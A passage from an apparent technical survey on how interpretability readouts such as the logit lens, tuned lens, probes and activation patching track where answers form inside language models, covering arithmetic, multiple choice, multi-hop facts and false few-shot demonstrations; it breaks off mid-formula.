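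From about layer 35, the numbers near the top of the ranking also came closer in value to the right sum. Surprisal can show this kind of partial progress. If a layer narrows 521 equally likely candidates to the ten from 440 to 449, the surprisal of 442 falls from 9 bits to 3.3. If another layer then determines the last digit, it falls to zero. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found steps of this type in a model whose predictions approached the correct sum layer by layer. Its 33rd layer favored even numbers, and its 45th helped determine the last digit. When all candidates are equally likely, knowing that the answer is even lowers its surprisal by one bit, and knowing its last digit lowers it by 3.3 bits. A plot of the top guess might not show any change at the 33rd layer.

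In GPT-NeoX-20B, attention brought the operands to the final position and the feedforward networks combined them into a result. GPT-2 XL, a weaker model that can't do these sums, showed no such division between attention and feedforward networks. We can't tell whether this division explains the skill, because only one model of each kind was compared and GPT-NeoX-20B has more than ten times as many parameters.

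Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, compared the logit lens with probes trained on each layer of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model that got 97% of additions right. Yan measured probe accuracy and rank.

| What the method recovers | Method | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a column carries | Probe, 2 classes | Near 100% by layer 19 |
| The sum, within a range of ten | Probe, 10 classes | Near 100% from layer 19 |
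| Each digit of the sum | Probe, 10 classes | High and stable after about layer 28 |
| The whole sum as top token | Logit lens | First time at layers 23 to 31 |

A probe could therefore decode the sum several layers before the lens ranked it first. In 45% of the 1,000 problems tested with the lens, the sum first reached the top rank at layer 30, although Yan's later discussion puts the peak at layer 28. The meaning of the gap between the probe and the lens depends on whether the model uses the information a probe can extract.

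According to Yan, the sum forms first and its separate digits become clear later. The design of the probes may explain some of this order. Each sum probe chose among ten neighboring values, such as 500 to 509, so it only had to recover the last digit. It also had 4,000 problems, split between training and testing, whereas the digit probes had 1,000 problems with sums from the whole three-digit range. The digit probes could therefore have succeeded later because their task was harder and they had less data. The printed formula for the lens also leaves out the final normalization, whose learned gain can change the ranking.

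### Multiple choice

In multiple-choice questions, an even larger share of the fall in surprisal can come from narrowing the output to the right kind of answer rather than choosing the answer itself. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, a uniform distribution over the vocabulary gives the correct letter 16 bits of surprisal. If there are four options, putting all the probability equally on their letters removes 14 bits, and choosing the correct one removes the other 2. Surprisal can therefore fall most of the way before the model gives any option a higher probability than the others.

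*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found roughly this order under the tuned lens, using average ranks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with options A to D, the letters rose into the top ranks within the first half of Pythia-6.9B's layers. The top-ranked letter then kept changing, with some bias toward A in the middle layers. On a sentiment test, "positive" ranked highest on average until the last layer.

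An experiment that doesn't rely on the lens supports the two phases. The researchers took the model's hidden state at the answer position of a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when the state was inserted in early layers, but switched to "positive" or "negative" when it was inserted in later ones. In three of the four models, this switch occurred at the same depth at which the lens showed all the valid options in the top ranks. In Llama 3 8B, the lens showed the transition too late because "neutral" and lowercase letters occupied some of the top ranks.

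*The Hard Decision Layer* looks only at the remaining 2 bits. At each layer, it ranks the option letters against each other under the logit lens, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. The layer of commitment is the one at which the average rank of the model's eventual choice improves the most. (The printed formula has its sign reversed and would select the largest worsening.) The study used four models and four datasets, with 100 questions from each. These are the results on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge:

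| Model | Layer of commitment | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy | Average rank of the final choice, before and at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 (56%) | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 2.54, 1.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 (63%) | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.97, 1.36 |
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 (69%) | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 2.42, 1.01 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 (80%) | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 2.45, 1.73 |

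If the letters were in random order, the final choice would have an average rank of 2.5, and Qwen is close to that just before layer 25. At layer 25 the average is 1.01, so the final choice already ranked first on 99 of the 100 questions. The change is therefore abrupt on individual questions, not only in the average. In Granite the average is still 1.73 at its chosen layer, so many questions must settle later. The name "hard decision" seems too strong for every model except Qwen.

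The layer where the change occurred was nonetheless stable. It was the same on all four datasets for Qwen and Mistral, and on three of the four for Llama and Granite. On the fourth, a set of graduate-level questions called SuperGPQA, it moved from 18 to 23 in Llama and from 32 to 33 in Granite. Fine-tuning Llama and Qwen didn't move the layer, except on SuperGPQA, where Llama's returned to 18. Using three or five answer options didn't move it either. With Roman numerals as labels, the layer stayed the same but the change was less sharp. With numerals, Qwen's accuracy on QASC, a set of science questions, went from 0.27 to 0.57 and rose to 0.77 by the end, whereas with letters it reached 0.70 almost at once.

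The paper suggests that the model has done most of its reasoning by this layer. If that reasoning determined where the model commits, it should generally commit later on harder questions, but Qwen commits at layer 25 on both CommonsenseQA, where it gets 86% right, and SuperGPQA, where it gets 41% right. The layer may instead be where the model turns an existing preference into a letter, or where the logit lens can first decode one. The weaker effect of Roman numerals fits either explanation. The paper also notes that larger models commit earlier, but it tests only one model of each size, each from a different developer.

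### Facts in one and two steps

Answers to factual questions are often names of several tokens, and the first token is usually the hardest to predict. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* followed correct answers under the tuned lens and recorded the layer at which each token first reached a given rank. One-token answers reached first place at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B, while the first token of a multi-token answer reached it at about layer 25 in both. In three-token answers, Pythia's tokens first appeared at about layers 27, 20 and 12, respectively. Later tokens can be easier because of the text before them. Once "New York" is in the text, for example, predicting "City" takes little knowledge of the Statue of Liberty. When the models recalled a wrong fact, multi-token answers didn't take more layers than one-token answers, so the extra depth isn't simply an effect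 of length.

Two-step questions require the model to find an entity that the prompt doesn't name. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, used prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". The intermediate entity is Mozart's mother, Maria, and the answer is Leopold. Their method scores each neuron by how much adding its output to the residual stream raises the log-probability of the model's prediction, or equivalently lowers its surprisal. It also traces which earlier neurons activated the important ones, so it covers the whole prompt, not just the last position.

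They first studied one-step questions in Llama 2 7B, whose layers they number from 0 to 31. At the position of "Mozart", layers 7 to 20 retrieved information about him, including the names of both parents. The model can't select the right name at this position because "mother" comes later in the prompt. At "mother" and at the last position, layers 20 to 31 combined this information with the relation to produce "Maria".

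To answer a two-step question, the model has to go through both stages twice. Yu and colleagues examined 568 such questions in which all three entities were people. The model preferred the right answer in 52.3% of them. Its most common error was to stop after the first step and prefer the intermediate person, which happened in 42.4%. In the remaining 5.3%, it preferred the person who would answer the question without its first step (Mozart's own spouse).

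Yu and colleagues attribute this to where "Maria" becomes available. The state at "mother" is the same whether the prompt continues with "is" or "'s spouse is", so its upper layers produce "Maria" as if she were the answer. In the failures, attention at the last position picks up "Maria" at about layer 28. Looking up her husband would require the layers from 7 onward, but only the last few remain. These layers raise the probability of "Leopold", but they raise that of "Maria" more. The surprisal of the right answer can therefore fall through the last layer even when the model answers wrongly, and the reason is visible only if the intermediate entity is plotted too.

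To test the explanation, they added a connection that lets layer 6 read the upper layers' states from a first pass through the model. After they trained this connection, accuracy on two-step questions rose from 4–12% to 35–48% across five models. This fits the idea that the information arrives too late. However, the original models used for comparison had no extra training, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the connection itself.

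Other studies disagree about how orderly the two steps are. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports logit-lens probabilities for a trained model in which layer 5 separates the two steps. The intermediate entity has a high probability at the first relation by that layer. In later layers, the answer's probability rises at the second relation while the relation word's probability falls. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) finds that in larger models, the final answer often becomes decodable at the last position as early as the intermediate entities do at the subject's position, or earlier. In Llama 3, the answer to four-step questions appeared before the first intermediate entity in every setting. This is hard to reconcile with a strict sequence of lookups, although the comparison is between different positions and an entity may be present before a readout can decode it.

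### Where the answer appears

The table lists the depths from these experiments. Only the idiom and two-step studies measured changes in surprisal or log-probability. The others used ranks, and one of them also used probabilities.

| Task | Model | Readout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms | GPT-2 XL | Logit lens | Surprisal falls most at layers 20 to 38 of 48 |
| Sums below 100 | GPT-NeoX-20B | Logit lens | Sum ranks first from layers 32 to 34 of 44 |
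| Sums up to 520 | GPT-NeoX-20B | Logit lens | Sum emerges at layers 35 to 40, jumps at 44 |
| Three-digit sums | LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | Logit lens | Sum first ranks first at layers 23 to 31 of 32 |
| Option letters | Four models | Logit lens, options only | Rank improves most at 56% to 80% of depth |
| One-token facts | Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B | Tuned lens | Answer first ranks first at about layers 15 and 20 of 32 |
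| Two-step facts | Llama 2 7B | Log-probability gain per neuron | Layers 20 to 31 (numbered from 0) produce the names |

In most of these tasks, the answer becomes recognizable in the second half of the network. In arithmetic and multiple choice, the right kind of token becomes more probable well before the right token does, under both lenses. It is less clear whether easier items settle in earlier layers. Small sums and function words do, but this may be because they are common in text. The layer at which the model commits to an answer hardly changed with the difficulty of the questions.

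The curve's shape at both ends depends more on the model and the readout. The early guesses are mostly frequent words under the tuned lens and mostly rare ones under the logit lens. The last step is abrupt in GPT-2 Small and gradual in Pythia-160M, though both models end with similar probabilities. The change in the middle also varies, with Qwen settling on a letter suddenly and Granite more gradually.

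The exact layers at which answers settle are hard to compare, even between closely related models. In 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1, all with 32 layers, option letters settle at about layer 18, one-token facts at 20 and three-digit sums at 23 to 31. These layers were measured in different ways, so their order may not reflect difficulty. The option letter is compared with only three other letters, while the sum is compared with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and the facts were measured with a lens trained to anticipate the output.

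## Answers that become likely in middle layers and are lost by the last

Some surprisal curves are U-shaped. The correct answer's surprisal falls through the first part of the network and then rises again, so the final output is wrong although an earlier readout was right. Such a curve alone can't establish what researchers who find one often conclude, that the model knew the answer and failed to give it. This is partly because surprisal also rises when a later layer raises a rival's logit and leaves the correct answer's logit unchanged.

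### False demonstrations

The best-known cases come from few-shot prompts, which show the model several solved examples before the question. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models up to 40 examples from text-classification datasets, with consistently wrong labels. In a sentiment task, for example, every positive sentence was labeled "negative" and every negative one "positive". They used the logit lens to measure how well each layer predicted the true label for a new input.

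In early layers, accuracy was similar whether the demonstrations were true or false. The two accuracies then diverged, and within each model this happened at about the same depth on almost every dataset. In GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, they diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the 14 datasets. After that, accuracy tended to rise with true demonstrations and fall with false ones. Halawi and colleagues call the fall "overthinking", since stopping the model early would have given better answers. In Llama 2 7B, the readout at layer 19 was more accurate than the final output on all 14 datasets.

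To find the cause, they removed parts of the late layers. These are the average accuracies with false demonstrations, in percent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points:

| Model | Full model | Without late layers | Without late attention | Without late feedforward networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

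The effect is large in GPT-J, modest in GPT-2 XL and too small to distinguish from noise in GPT-NeoX-20B. In GPT-J nearly all of it comes from attention, which suggests that the late layers copy false labels from the examples. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads (the parallel units within each attention step) that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new input. They used a toy dataset to pick the top five in GPT-J. Removing five random heads did little. Removing the top five closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false demonstrations, averaged over the 14 real datasets, so more than half of the gap has some other cause.

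These results concern accuracy, and a readout can be accurate while the true label has a high surprisal. For a task with two labels, Halawi and colleagues count a readout as correct if the true label's probability is above its own median over the dataset. Suppose "positive" has a median probability of 1 in 10,000 at layer 14. If its probability after a positive sentence is 1 in 5,000, the readout counts as correct, even though the surprisal of "positive" is 12.3 bits. Accuracy can therefore rise and then fall across the layers without a matching fall and rise in surprisal.

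Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, on which the logit lens works badly. On SICK, a dataset about how the meanings of two sentences relate, accuracy with false demonstrations peaked at about 40% to 45% in an early layer of each model and fell to chance by the last layer. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the logit lens. However, the tuned lens can predict an answer before the model has formed one. Because its maps are trained on ordinary text, where consistently mislabeled examples are rare, that answer might be the true label.

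It's also debatable which answer is correct. After forty examples that call positive sentences negative, "negative" is a reasonable continuation for another positive sentence. On the tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the specific label that the false examples implied, so the late layers were following a pattern, not just adding noise. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a similar case, off-by-one addition, in which the examples give sums one too high, such as 2 + 2 = 5. It argues that in both cases the model works in two steps, the second of which uses the result of the first. The ordinary sum would then become likely in the middle layers because the model uses it to compute the answer the examples call for. Its surprisal would trace a U even if the model did the task perfectly.

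Halawi and colleagues also replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in the false demonstrations, and readouts from early layers no longer beat chance. The early layers' success therefore depends on the meaning of the label words, as we would expect if those layers classify the sentence without much help from the examples.

Accuracy also falls when only some of the examples are wrong. With 40 examples, GPT-J lost 12 points of accuracy when the labels were wrong half the time and 28 points when they were all wrong. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) reports a substantial loss from a single corrupted example on tasks where the model has to infer a rule.

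### Counting letters

Even when a prompt contains no misleading examples, language models can get simple questions wrong while their hidden states contain relevant information. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with answers split evenly among 1, 2 and 3. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their accuracy was close to 33%, the rate for random guessing. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma answered "1" for most words, while Llama spread its answers about evenly.

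Datta and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the count from the hidden states and tested them on words not used in training. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers of every model. At the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer, the probes for Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%. Some of the information seems to be lost between the two positions.

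Testing a probe on new words keeps it from relying on memorized counts for each word, but the probe can still do the counting itself. Different words share tokens, so if the state at the end of a word keeps traces of the word's tokens, a linear probe can learn how many p's each token contributes and add them up. The model could then hold the spelling of the tokens without computing the total.

The evidence for suppression comes mainly from applying the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the model answered wrongly. Datta and colleagues measured how much each part of a layer changed the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the correct count. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last feedforward network widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention by about 9, and its feedforward network by about 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feedforward network widened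 it by about 7.5 points and the other late components hardly at all. Datta and colleagues conclude that the components that widened the gap suppress the correct answer.

A widening gap between the probabilities of the wrong and correct answers is weak evidence that the correct answer became likely and was then lost. On prompts chosen because the model got them wrong, the wrong answer must be more probable at the last layer. Both probabilities are usually near zero in early layers, so the gap has to widen somewhere. Suppose the probability of the wrong answer, "1", rises from 0.01 to 0.5 while that of the correct answer, "2", rises from 0.01 to 0.3. The gap grows from 0 to 20 percentage points, but the surprisal of "2" falls from 6.6 bits to 1.7, and its curve is not U-shaped.

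In Qwen, the late layers may favor "1" for every word. If so, the same components would raise the probability of the correct answer when the count is 1. Repeating the measurement on words whose correct count is 1, and plotting the surprisal of that count, would show whether the components lower the probability of the correct answer whatever it is or only favor "1".

Datta and colleagues also used activation patching, which copies a hidden state or a component's output from one prompt into the run of another. In Qwen2.5-3B, copying one attention head's output from the prompt with the right count made the model favor that count less, by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two prompts. They assign this head to the last layer, but its label, L32, would put it a few layers lower in a 36-layer model, so it may not be part of the last-layer attention identified with the lens. They consider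 patching less precise than the lens for isolating suppression.

### A word the model should not say

In Rana's experiment on forbidden words, the curve tracks an answer that the model should avoid, so a late rise in surprisal is the desired result. The clearest comparison uses 903 prompts on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would produce the word with a probability of at least 0.8 without the ban. When the prompt forbade the word, the model avoided it on 465 prompts and used it on 438.

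Without the instruction, the logit-lens curves of the two groups of prompts are almost identical and end at mean probabilities of 0.93 and 0.94. With it, they separate in layers 22 to 27, the last six of the model's 28. When the model fails to follow the instruction, the word's probability keeps rising and ends at 0.86, or about 0.2 bits of surprisal. When the model follows it, the probability peaks near layer 25 and then falls to 0.22, or about 2.2 bits. The surprisal curve is therefore U-shaped for the successful prompts, and treating that shape as a sign of error would flag the wrong group.

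Rana defines failure by whether the word appears in the model's most probable answer. This definition partly guarantees that the curves differ at the last layer, but it doesn't explain why they stay close until layer 22, although a probability scale could hide earlier differences. The definition also doesn't require the word to become likely before it is suppressed.

In the last layer, attention lowers the word's logit by 1.2 when the model follows the instruction and by 0.8 when it fails to. This difference of 0.4 is much smaller than the 2.7-logit difference between the feedforward contributions in the two cases.

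Rana also took hidden states from runs without the instruction and patched them into runs with it, at the position that predicts the answer. Up to layer 17, this had almost no effect, presumably because later layers could still get the instruction from other positions. At layer 26, patching raised the word's probability by 0.24 on prompts where the model had followed the instruction. The larger rise at layer 27, 0.38, is the difference between the two runs' outputs, since no layers remain after the patch. Where the model had failed to follow the instruction, patching lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15. In those runs the instruction had, on average, made the word more likely, perhaps because the instruction names the word.

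### Whether the model knew the answer

Halawi and colleagues began by conjecturing that a model given false demonstrations encodes the right answer but outputs the wrong one. They consider a correct logit-lens readout better evidence of this than a successful probe, because the answer lies in a direction that the model later decodes. But the readout from a middle layer can also be correct for reasons unrelated to the question.

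The readout may favor one answer on every prompt. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave models eight examples with the same label, such as "cat", and then a description of a dog. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens preferred "dog" to "cat" on about 100% of the dog descriptions at layers 9 to 11 and on none by layer 14. Liu infers that the model computes the right answer and then overwrites it. However, a lens that preferred "dog" at those layers for any description would also score 100%.

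A bias in the lens would produce a score of 100% in both conditions, which is what Liu found. The control with balanced, correct labels therefore does not rule out such a bias, although Liu argues that it does because the lens is the same in both conditions. Even with the control's good examples, accuracy then fell from near 100% to 49%, which is about chance. Liu did not test the lens on descriptions of cats. If it still prefers "dog" for these, the middle layers did not identify the animal.

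Liu also patched attention outputs from control prompts into three layers of Pythia-1B. This raised the probability of "dog" from 0.05 to 0.43, close to the control's 0.44. The result is good evidence that those layers carry the effect of the examples, but it does not show that earlier layers had the answer.

Bias is harder to notice when a study looks only at errors. Consider 100 invented yes-or-no questions, a model that leans toward "no" in its final output, and a layer 12 whose readout is always "yes":

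| Correct answer | Questions | Right at the last layer | Right at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| No | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 50 |

Layer 12 is right on 40 of the 45 questions the model gets wrong, but it contains no information about any of them. The 40 correct answers therefore don't show that the model knew the answer to 89% of the questions it missed. Scoring each correct answer separately exposes the layer's bias. Halawi and colleagues' median rule also removes it, because the rule credits a label at a layer only when that label is more likely than usual there.

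When there are few options, the correct one may also take first place in a middle layer by chance. If each readout ranked four options at random, a single readout would be right 25% of the time, but at least one of ten independent readouts would be right 94% of the time. Neighboring layers are far from independent, so the true figure is lower, though it can still be well above 25%. A useful control is to count how often an option that is neither correct nor the model's final choice takes first place and then loses it. If this happens as often as it does for the correct option, the middle layers did not favor the correct answer. Chance is a poor explanation when the target comes from the whole vocabulary, as in *Darkness Visible*, where the correct token reached first place and then lost it at about 8% of positions. A default preference for frequent words is more likely than chance to explain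 that result.

A layer can also look better than the last because someone chose it after seeing the results. Suppose 30 readouts all have a true accuracy of 60% and a test has 100 questions. If their errors were independent, the best readout would score about 70% by luck. Choosing the layer on one set of questions and testing it on another removes this advantage. Halawi and colleagues' results are less open to this problem, since the same layer of GPT-J, layer 16, beat the final output on all but one dataset, and they chose the five heads on data they didn't use for the test. Belrose and colleagues' broader claim, that for most models and tasks some layer outperforms the last, is weaker because a noisy curve will often contain such a layer. Their SICK result is more convincing because all three models peak early and then fall to chance.

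Any possible sign of lost knowledge also has to be checked against the prompts that the model gets right. In Rana's tests, the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this attention pattern does not explain the failures. An increase in the word's probability under the instruction is a better sign, since it occurred in 27% of failures and 13% of successes.

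GPT-J with false demonstrations remains the best evidence of an answer that the middle layers held and the output lost. But its accuracy without the late layers was 47.7%, well below the 65.5% that the full model reached with true demonstrations, so the model could be said to have "known" the answers to only some of the questions. The median rule also relies on the other inputs in the dataset, which the model does not have when it answers a single question. A researcher may be able to recover a prompt's true label from layer 16 by comparing many prompts, even if the label never ranks first on that prompt. Lincroft and colleagues also caution that the logit lens shows what information is present at a layer, which may differ from what the model uses.

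## Whether an answer that can be read is one the model uses

Suppose a readout gives the right answer a surprisal of 0.5 bits at layer 20 of a 28-layer model. One could take this as evidence for at least four different claims:

- Someone can decode the answer from the state at layer 20.
- The model has computed the answer by layer 20.
- Later layers use the answer that the state at layer 20 holds.
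- The model would output the answer if it stopped at layer 20.

If the readout is the logit lens, the claim about stopping at layer 20 is true by definition, because the lens treats that layer as the last. The answer is also decodable there, since the lens has decoded it. But the model may not have computed it. For example, a readout that favors "the" on every prompt will be right whenever the next word is "the". Later layers may also not use the answer from layer 20. They may recompute it from the words of the question, in which case erasing it at layer 20 would leave the output unchanged.

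A high surprisal under the logit lens shows only that the model would not give the answer if it stopped at that layer. A low surprisal under the tuned lens supports a weaker claim than one under the logit lens. It shows only that an affine map can produce the answer from that layer, and a model that stopped there would not have that map. The Jacobian lens comes closer to measuring whether the model uses the answer, but it averages over many prompts, and the average may not hold for the prompt being studied.

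Researchers who train probes ran into this problem long ago. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued many kinds of information present in hidden states. It cautions that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of that information.

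### Activation patching

Finding out whether later layers use something requires changing it and watching the output. Activation patching does this with two prompts, a donor such as "The capital of France is" and a recipient such as "The capital of Italy is". It runs the donor and saves the hidden state at "is" after some layer $\ell$. It then runs the recipient, replaces the state at the same position and layer with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the saved state contained enough to produce that answer.

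Surprisal gives a convenient scale for the effect. Let $S_{\text{rec}}$ be the final surprisal of the donor's answer in the recipient's normal run, $S_{\text{don}}$ its final surprisal in the donor's run, and $S_{\text{patch},\ell}$ its final surprisal after a patch at layer $\ell$. The effect of the patch is

$$E_\ell = \frac{S_{\text{rec}} - S_{\text{patch},\ell}}{S_{\text{rec}} - S_{\text{don}}}$$

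If "Paris" has a surprisal of 12 bits after the question about Italy and 1 bit after the question about France, a patch that brings it down to 6.5 bits has an effect of 0.5.

This curve goes from 0 to 1 in every model, so only the depth at which it rises is informative. The two prompts have the same length and end in the same word, so their states at "is" are identical before the first layer, and a patch there has no effect. A patch after the last layer replaces the output, so its effect is 1.

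The depth at which a patch works can differ from the depth at which the answer forms. A patch can work when the donor's state holds only "France" and "capital", because later layers can retrieve "Paris" from them. It can also fail when the state already holds "Paris", because later layers can attend to the position of "Italy" and compute "Rome" again. A patch that works shows that the state at that layer contained enough information to determine the output. Whether the state contained the answer itself depends on the choice of donor.

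### A product that the logit lens shows late

A 2026 exchange about multiplication in Qwen2.5-7B shows how far a surprisal curve can lag behind. It began when a blogger tried natural language autoencoders, a method from Anthropic, to find out how the model multiplies. The method trains one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. A trained pair was available for layer 20 of Qwen's 28 layers.

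Qwen writes a product one digit per token. While it was answering "7 multiplied by 24" with 168, the descriptions of its states mentioned other problems, such as 2 × 8 = 16 when the next digit was 6. Across many problems, the corresponding digit of the other problem's answer matched the digit Qwen wrote next in 90.5% of cases, compared with 15% when the blogger shuffled the pairs. Yet the logit lens gave the digit Qwen wrote next a very low probability at layer 20.

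The mismatch had two possible explanations. Qwen might already have had the digit at layer 20 in coordinates that the lens can't decode, or the describing model, which can also multiply, might have finished the multiplication itself. The blogger's tests gave mixed evidence. When Qwen got a digit wrong, the description hinted at the same wrong digit in 88 of 137 cases and at the right one only once, so the describer was not simply doing correct arithmetic, though it started as a copy of Qwen and might make the same mistakes. But when the blogger edited the description to name another digit, rebuilt the state from it and put that state back into Qwen, Qwen produced the intended digit only about 5% of the time.

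A member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied with patching experiments on prompts of the form "For example 7x24=168". These recorded the hidden states at the equals sign and at the digits of the answer, for a large table of problems, and then patched them into other problems in three ways:

- the state from a single problem with the desired answer
- the average state over all problems with that answer
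- the average state over all problems with a given digit in a given place

At layer 20, the model almost never gave the patched-in answer. The probability of that answer rose over layers 22 to 24, with small differences between digits and methods, and the effect was complete by layer 24. The logit lens readings had barely begun to change by then.

The averaged patches show more than that something relevant had reached those positions. A single donor state for 7 × 24 might still hold the 7 and the 24, and later layers might multiply them. The average over problems with the answer 168 also includes 6 × 28 and 8 × 21, so it holds no single pair of factors to multiply. The average over all problems whose answer has a 6 in the middle blurs the factors further. Since these patches worked at about the same depth as the single one, the states at layer 24 probably held the digits, or at least features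 that together determine each digit, such as whether it is even and roughly how large it is. The last few layers then had to turn this into the form that the unembedding decodes.

Using the late fall in surprisal to date the multiplication would therefore place it too late, at layers that mostly convert a finished result. The failure at layer 20 is less conclusive, because attention could still bring in the original factors after the patch and overwrite the new digit.

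The blogger also trained linear probes to predict the output digit. At layer 20 the probe was right 50.8% of the time, and the right digit was among its top three guesses 90% of the time. It was about as confident at layer 5, where the model is unlikely to have multiplied anything. According to the reply, attention had already moved information about the factors to that position, and the probe did a little arithmetic on it. A probe can do better than chance without multiplying the factors. If their last digits are random, the product ends in an even digit 75% of the time, and if one factor ends in 5, the product must end in 0 or 5.

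Sometimes a value becomes readable at the depth where the model uses it. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. Under the Jacobian lens, the intermediate value 21 ranks first at about 71% of the network's depth, 42 follows about eight percentage points later, and 49 ranks first in the final layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that, in patching experiments, the same depths matter for the computation.

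### The right concept in the wrong language

The answer can also appear in a middle layer as a different word from the one the curve tracks. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Meta's Llama 2 models, which were trained on text that was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. One task gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", to translate. The researchers chose Chinese words that are a single token and have a single-token English translation, so they could read the probabilities of both words, in this case "花" and "flower", directly from each layer.

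In the first half of the layers, neither word had any noticeable probability. "Flower" then rose sharply and fell again, while "花" grew slowly, overtook it, and shot up in the last five layers. In the 80-layer model, Wendler and colleagues distinguish three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the readout | Dominant language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits, close to the 15 bits of a uniform guess | None |
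| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

A surprisal curve for "花" alone would stay high through layers in which the readout was already quite sure of the flower. If the model stopped at layer 60, it would typically answer in English, so the claim about stopping is false for the Chinese word. The claim that the model has worked out the meaning by then may well be true. (The published curves show probabilities, so the surprisal of "花" may have fallen by several bits during its slow growth.)

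Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it would have learned to turn states that resemble "flower" into "花", hiding all this.

Wendler and colleagues also argue against the simple reading that the model translates into English and then into Chinese. A token's logit is the dot product of the state with that token's row of the unembedding, so a part of the state affects the logits only to the extent that it lines up with the rows, however much later layers need it. The rows span the whole space, so every direction has some effect, but they are spread unevenly, and many directions have little. The researchers measured how closely the state lines up with the rows, relative to how closely the rows line up with one another. This figure stayed at around 20% until about layer 70 and then rose to 30%, just as the Chinese word became more probable than the English one. Most of the state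 therefore had a role other than favoring an English word. They suggest that the middle layers hold concepts, and that the English words happen to lie closest to them.

The logit lens cannot show whether the later layers use the part of the state that looks English. An experiment on Anthropic's Claude models suggests that later layers can use it. The prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the Jacobian lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced these with "long" and "longer" inside the model, the answer changed from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long".

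### Readouts that rely on what later layers ignore

A trained readout can use any feature that helps it predict, including one the model doesn't use. Suppose a hidden state has one feature for "this text is in Spanish" and another for "this text contains accented letters". The later layers use only the first, in a way that an affine map can't copy exactly. The two features nearly always occur together in the training text, so the map can improve its fit by relying partly on the accents. Its surprisal curve will look good, but erasing the accent feature will change the readout without changing the model's output. Training the readout on the model's own output, as with the tuned lens, doesn't prevent this, because the accents help predict that output too.

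Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens for this failure with a method they call causal basis extraction. It searches for the directions in the hidden state that matter most to the lens and then checks whether they matter to the model. To erase a direction $v$, they set the state's component along it to its average over the dataset, so that it no longer varies from one input to another. If $r(h, v)$ is the state after erasure, the influence of $v$ on a function $f$ is

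$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[\text{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h, v))\big)\big]$$

An optimizer uses a sample of 131,072 tokens to look for the direction with the greatest influence on $f$, here the tuned lens. It then looks for the most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Next, the experiment erases each direction from the model's hidden states at all positions at once, runs the later layers, and measures how much the final output changes.

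At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. If the lens relied on features the model ignores, some directions would have a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model, but none did. Pythia 410M has 24 layers, so this result comes from a late stage, with only six layers left that could treat the state differently from the lens.

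Two functions can depend on the same direction in opposite ways, so Belrose and colleagues added a test of stimulus-response alignment. They change the hidden state and record how the lens's distribution shifts (the stimulus) and how the model's final distribution shifts (the response). Their comparison comes from a geometry for probability distributions, but in terms of surprisal it is a weighted correlation. Let $d_j$ be the change in token $j$'s surprisal under the lens, $r_j$ the change in its surprisal at the output, and $w_j$ its probability in the model's unmodified output. With weighted averages $\bar d$ and $\bar r$,

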